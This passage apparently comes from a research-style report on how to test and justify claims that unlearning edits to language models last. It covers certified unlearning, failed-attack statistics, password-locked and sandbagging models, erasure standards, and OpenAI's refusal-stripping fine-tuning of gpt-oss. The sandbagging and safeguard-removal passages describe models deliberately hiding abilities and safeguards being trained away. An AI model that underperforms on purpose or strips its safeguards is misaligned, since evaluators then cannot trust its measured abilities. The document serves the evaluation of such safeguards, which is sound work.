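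The method becomes harder to use as models grow. Noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights moves the model by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, while the limit on the gradient stays the same. With 8 billion weights instead of 20,000, the noise would move the model about 630 times as far. Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image network, in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. The network's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

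Dolgova and Stich also explain why a method with such a strong guarantee can't be much faster than retraining. Suppose the method takes a fixed number of steps, gives nearly the same result from any starting weights, and always ends with an accurate model. It would then have to produce an accurate model from random weights in the same number of steps, which amounts to training from scratch.

They avoid this by requiring similar results from only two starting points, the original model and the retrained one. They also add noise to one part of the network at a time. When they removed a whole class of pictures, their method took 0.85 minutes and gave 83.4% accuracy on test pictures, while retraining took 46 minutes and gave 86.1%.

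Dolgova and Stich's proof requires the distance between the original model and one retrained without some of the data, which nobody knows without retraining. They estimated it by training ten pairs of networks, with and without that data. If the estimate is too low, they can recalculate a weaker guarantee for the same edited model. The guarantee therefore depends on a measurement that would take far too much compute for a large language model.

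*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also compares certified methods on small image classifiers, and reports no usable result for Guo and colleagues' method on the two larger ones. According to *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), guarantees of exact and certified removal do not transfer to language models in which training updates all the weights.

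A developer can still get a perfect certificate by never training the language model on the data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have such a certificate for every document the filter removed. We know without testing that no attack can exploit what those documents would have taught the models. But researchers had to run an experiment to find out how quickly fine-tuning on questions from WMDP-Bio could raise one model's score on that test.

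## From failed attacks to a justified claim

Nobody can yet prove a useful lower bound on recovery time for an edited large language model. A developer claiming that an edit will last therefore usually has only a list of failed attacks as evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on whether those attacks would have succeeded if the model had still contained the knowledge.

Statisticians call that probability the power of a test. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that an edit removed some knowledge or only hid it. An attack finds hidden knowledge with probability $p$, its power, and gives a false alarm with probability $f$ when there is nothing to find. If the attack finds nothing, the probability that the knowledge is still in the weights falls from one half to

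$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+(1-f)}.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a failed attack with 90% power lowers the probability from 50% to about 10%. A failed attack with 30% power lowers it only to 42%, and one with 5% power leaves it at 50%, no matter how much computing the attack used.

A tester needs two other models to measure how powerful an attack is, because nobody knows whether the edited model still has the knowledge. The first is a model that certainly has the knowledge but doesn't show it, and the attack must recover that knowledge. The second is the comparison model that was never trained on the knowledge, which the tester uses to measure how much of it the attack itself teaches.

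Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack raises the model that hides the knowledge to 60% on a test, the never-trained model to 30% and the edited model to 31%. The edited model has then recovered $(31-30)/(60-30)$, or about 3%, of what the attack can recover. If the hiding model had reached only 32%, the edited model's 31% would be almost no evidence that the edit removed the knowledge. This control would have shown that Chen and colleagues' attack with plain gradient descent was too weak, since it recovered nothing from any model.

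The number of questions also limits how small a recovery the test can detect. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the one-point difference is about nine points, so the edited model might really have recovered a third of the knowledge. Cutting the margin to three points would take 1,800 questions, more than WMDP-Bio contains.

### Models that hide an ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that can serve as the first control. The researchers fine-tuned each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. Each model's performance with the password shows that the ability is still there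 and how much of it an attack should recover.

They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, including some locked with a different password.

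The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model performed better than that model but worse than it did with the password. It was also much worse at explaining mistakes in programs than it was with the password, even when the demonstrations were good, probably because it could not imitate them well.

A password lock is therefore a useful control, because an attack that can't open it is too weak to count as evidence. But the lock is easy to break, so an attack that opens it may still miss knowledge that is better hidden. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds circuit breaking to a password lock, which is meant to make it harder to break. Without the password, this model's activations change as well as its answers. Ideally, the control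 model should hide knowledge in much the same way as the edit might. It should also have learned that knowledge in the same way as the edited model, since Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial than knowledge from pretraining.

Tests can have very low power when someone sets out to defeat the testers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and a blue team had to identify which of five models were doing so. The blue team classified one model correctly when it relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, and two after it added methods that involve training. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

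Fine-tuning on a single demonstration exposed one model that the blue team had missed. But fine-tuning on tasks where the models were already doing their best didn't help, perhaps because the models weren't hiding any ability on those tasks. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the models were password-locked on the training problems too, so a tester who knew only those results might expect too much from training on related tasks. The game was harsher than most tests of unlearning because the red team trained its models specifically to hide what they could do.

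### Forty failures

Suppose an attack method passes both controls, and a tester then runs 40 attacks on the edited model, all of which fail. If each attack had the same chance $q$ of success, independently of the others, the probability of 40 failures would be $(1-q)^{40}$. The highest success rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%.$$

With 95% confidence, 40 failed attacks rule out only success rates above about 7%. For larger numbers of failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures, and it takes 299 failures to get below 1%.

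A success rate of 7.2%, the worst case the results allow, is not reassuring, because at that rate there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the next 40 attacks succeeds. Even a tester who started by treating every success rate as equally likely would put that chance at about 49%.

The calculation also overstates the evidence from most published tests, because runs that differ only in their settings are not independent. They often share the same data, optimiser and starting weights, and an automatic search may choose each setting based on earlier results. Suppose the 40 runs were really four attacks with ten settings each, and the ten settings always failed together. There would then be only four independent failures, which are consistent with a success rate of up to 53%. Tuning is still worth doing because it makes each attack stronger, but a whole search that fails should count as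 one failed attack.

More seriously, the formula assumes that future attacks will resemble a random sample of those already tried. Deliberate attackers don't choose at random. They can read about the defence, look for its weak point and copy attacks that worked for others. A claim about them depends on whether any attack within their resources would succeed, and no number of failed attacks can rule that out.

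Statistical estimates are more reliable for customers who aren't trying to undo the edit. A developer could randomly sample 300 of the fine-tuning jobs these customers run. If none restored the knowledge, the share of such jobs that do would probably be below 1%, at least until customers changed their data or training software.

### Who should run the attacks

The attacks are not a random sample, so it matters who chose them. Attacks on TAR and RepNoise that had failed when the developers ran them often succeeded once Qi and colleagues changed them slightly. A failed attack is better evidence if the attacker studied the defence first and designed the attack to exploit its weaknesses. Adding layers to undo SpecDef is such an attack, and searching over learning rates would not have found it.

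Independent testers have less reason to stop once the defence looks good, but they need permission as well as access. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently give legal protection to people who test safety in good faith, and even create legal or technical obstacles for them. If nobody has published an attack on such a model, that may only mean few people have tried.

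An open challenge would bring in more people and methods, but it has the same problem if nobody wins. A developer could put random strings into a model's training data, unlearn them, publish the edited weights and offer a prize for any of the strings. Nobody could find the strings elsewhere, so a correct entry would prove that they were still in the weights. As a control, the developer could also publish a second model whose strings are known to be hidden rather than removed. If entrants often extracted strings from the second model but never from the first, that would be much stronger evidence that the first model's strings were gone than if they extracted nothing from either. Random strings may be easier to remove than knowledge from thousands of documents, though, so the result might not apply to a subject such as virology.

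### How others define permanent erasure

People who dispose of old computers also need to know whether data is gone for good. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines successful erasure as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The July 2025 draft describes three grades of erasure. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent to each for a language model.

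| Grade | Recovery it must prevent | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the device's ordinary interface | Prompts no longer bring out the knowledge |
| Purge | Recovery with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while the device may remain usable | The best attacks on the weights fail, and the model remains useful |
| Destroy | The same, and nobody can store data on the device again | The developer sets every weight to zero |

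The final version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, September 2025) keeps the definition. According to NIST (2025), it replaces most details of particular techniques with references to other standards, such as IEEE 2883. Experts can therefore update the techniques without redefining what counts as erased.

Unlearning would be a difficult case under these guidelines, because it tries to erase part of a model and keep the rest. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer to erase a whole device, since it is hard to verify that sensitive data did not spill into other areas. In their example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of storage, but the user can reach only 900. Overwriting those 900 may leave data in the remainder, much as an edit that passes every prompt-based test may leave knowledge in the weights.

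They also distinguish between checking that a procedure finished and checking that it worked. A machine for demagnetising disks may run perfectly on a flash-memory drive and leave the data intact, because flash memory isn't magnetic. An unlearning run may also reach its target loss without removing anything. They recommend a certificate for each device, recording the serial number, method, tool version, means of verification, date and person responsible. A developer could issue a similar certificate for an edited model, replacing the serial number with a digital fingerprint of the released file.

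The comparison with erasing a drive is limited, because a drive still counts as erased if someone later copies the file back from elsewhere. The NIST standard therefore fits private details better than published biology, which an attacker can teach the model again.

The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) explains when a language model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. Both the likelihood of extracting a person's data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time, the other information available and how technology is developing.

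This standard applies to every person in the training data, so a low average rate of extraction isn't enough. The standard also depends on who has access to the model, so a regulator may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB notes that measures affecting only a model's outputs may make queries safer without reducing the risk from somebody who has the weights.

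The European Data Protection Board treats passing tests against today's best attacks as evidence only that a model withstands those attacks. It says the developer should document the threat model and who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If the regulator can't confirm from this documentation that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The developer therefore has to justify the claim even if no one has broken the model.

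NIST's purge grade covers the best laboratory techniques whether or not anyone is likely to use them, while the EDPB considers only what people are reasonably likely to do. The purge grade is therefore the safer standard for a claim about weights that a hostile government might download. The EDPB's test suits a company's internal model better, since an expensive attack by an outsider may be very unlikely.

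### One claim at four strengths

Suppose a developer has edited a model to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology and finished testing it in December 2026. The table gives four versions of the developer's claim, which differ in strength. The limits and dates are invented.

| Strength | Claim | Evidence needed | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output suppressed | When prompted, the released model scores within 3 points of a never-trained model. | Tests of the exact released file with several question formats and prompting methods, all of which bring out the knowledge in the original model | 1 June 2027, or when anyone changes the weights |
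| Resists stated fine-tuning | No listed attack costing up to $1,000 raises the score above 40% without ruining the model. | The best result of each tuned attack, proof that the same attacks work on a model known to hide the knowledge, and tests by outsiders | 1 June 2027, or when someone finds a better attack within the budget |
| No easier than learning afresh | Under the fastest known attack, the model relearns no sooner than one that never had the knowledge. | A closely matched never-trained model, separate tuning and rescaling for each model, and a margin of error for the ratio of recovery times | 1 June 2027, or when a new attack speeds up the edited model more |
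| Proved bound | Every attack in a stated family needs at least 100,000 updates. | A proof, a check that the released weights satisfy its assumptions, and reasons to expect real attackers to stay within the family | None for the proof, but 1 June 2027 for the estimated cost of 100,000 updates |

A developer can't assume that a claim lower in the table includes those above it. A model may be at least as hard to teach as one that never had the knowledge and still learn it for less than $1,000. A proof that covers only plain gradient descent gives no protection against someone who uses Adam. The developer should therefore state each claim separately, with the abilities the model must keep.

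The six-month expiry date is a choice and doesn't follow from any formula. It should be sooner if attacks are improving quickly or the measured score is close to the limit. Chandramouli and Hibbard also ask organisations to consider how long the data will remain sensitive. A home address may stay sensitive for decades, so a privacy claim about it may need many renewals.

The developer can't recall downloaded copies of the weights when a claim expires. Before release, the developer therefore has to decide whether releasing them would still be acceptable if the claim turned out to be false the day after it expired.

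### Planning for the safeguard to fail

Developers of popular open-weight models have mostly not made claims of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, up to October, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. None of it mentioned training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The documentation for six of the families mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in three sentences or fewer. The developers may have done more than they reported, but they published no claim about durability for outsiders to check.

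OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and measured how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. This attacker could do extensive further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

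The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for certain answers. This reduced refusals to nearly 0% and preserved the model's general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity.

The biology model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It outscored o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On a set of outside tests, the biology model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The cybersecurity training made little difference,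 and the resulting model never outscored o3. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The main advantage of this approach is that the decision didn't depend on the refusals lasting, but it did require the simulated attacker to be good enough. If the training failed to bring out an ability that the model had, OpenAI would have underestimated the danger, just as a weak recovery attack makes an edit look permanent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and restoring the documents filtered out of pretraining might have helped. Password-locked models, which Greenblatt and colleagues designed to test this kind of measurement, could serve as a control here too.

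Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also miss a gradual rise in risk. Each release may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but a series of them could add up to a large increase. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their comparison also depends on which models were available in mid-2025, so it needs an expiry date, just as a claim about durability does.

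Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide software for measuring a model before and after somebody removes its safeguards. They estimate its dangerous capability as

$$\text{accuracy on WMDP} \times \text{share of dangerous requests it answers}.$$

The tests covered Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. After their safeguards were removed, in one case by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests and answers, the models answered up to 95%. Their accuracy on WMDP-Bio hardly changed, so the safeguards had affected their willingness to answer but not their knowledge.

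Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. At 85% accuracy, a model that answers 4% of dangerous requests gets a score of 0.03, and one that answers 95% gets 0.81. Larger models know more, so removing their safeguards exposes more knowledge, and the gap between the two scores grows with size. A developer who tested only the protected models would see almost no increase in danger from the smallest to the largest.

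The score is only a rough guide. A model that guessed every answer on WMDP and answered every request would get 0.25. In most cases, fine-tuning also made answers to ordinary questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, which the score doesn't capture. None of the models had safeguards designed to resist tampering, so the results don't show how much such safeguards would narrow the gap.

A developer who assumes that a change will be reversed can justify a release only if the model is safe enough without it. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" level, and suggest that developers will then need ways to stop users from training models for certain tasks. A developer who relied on such a method would again have to show how long it lasts. Measuring the unprotected model doesn't solve the problem for private details, because anyone who extracts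 an address from it has already done the harm the edit was meant to prevent.
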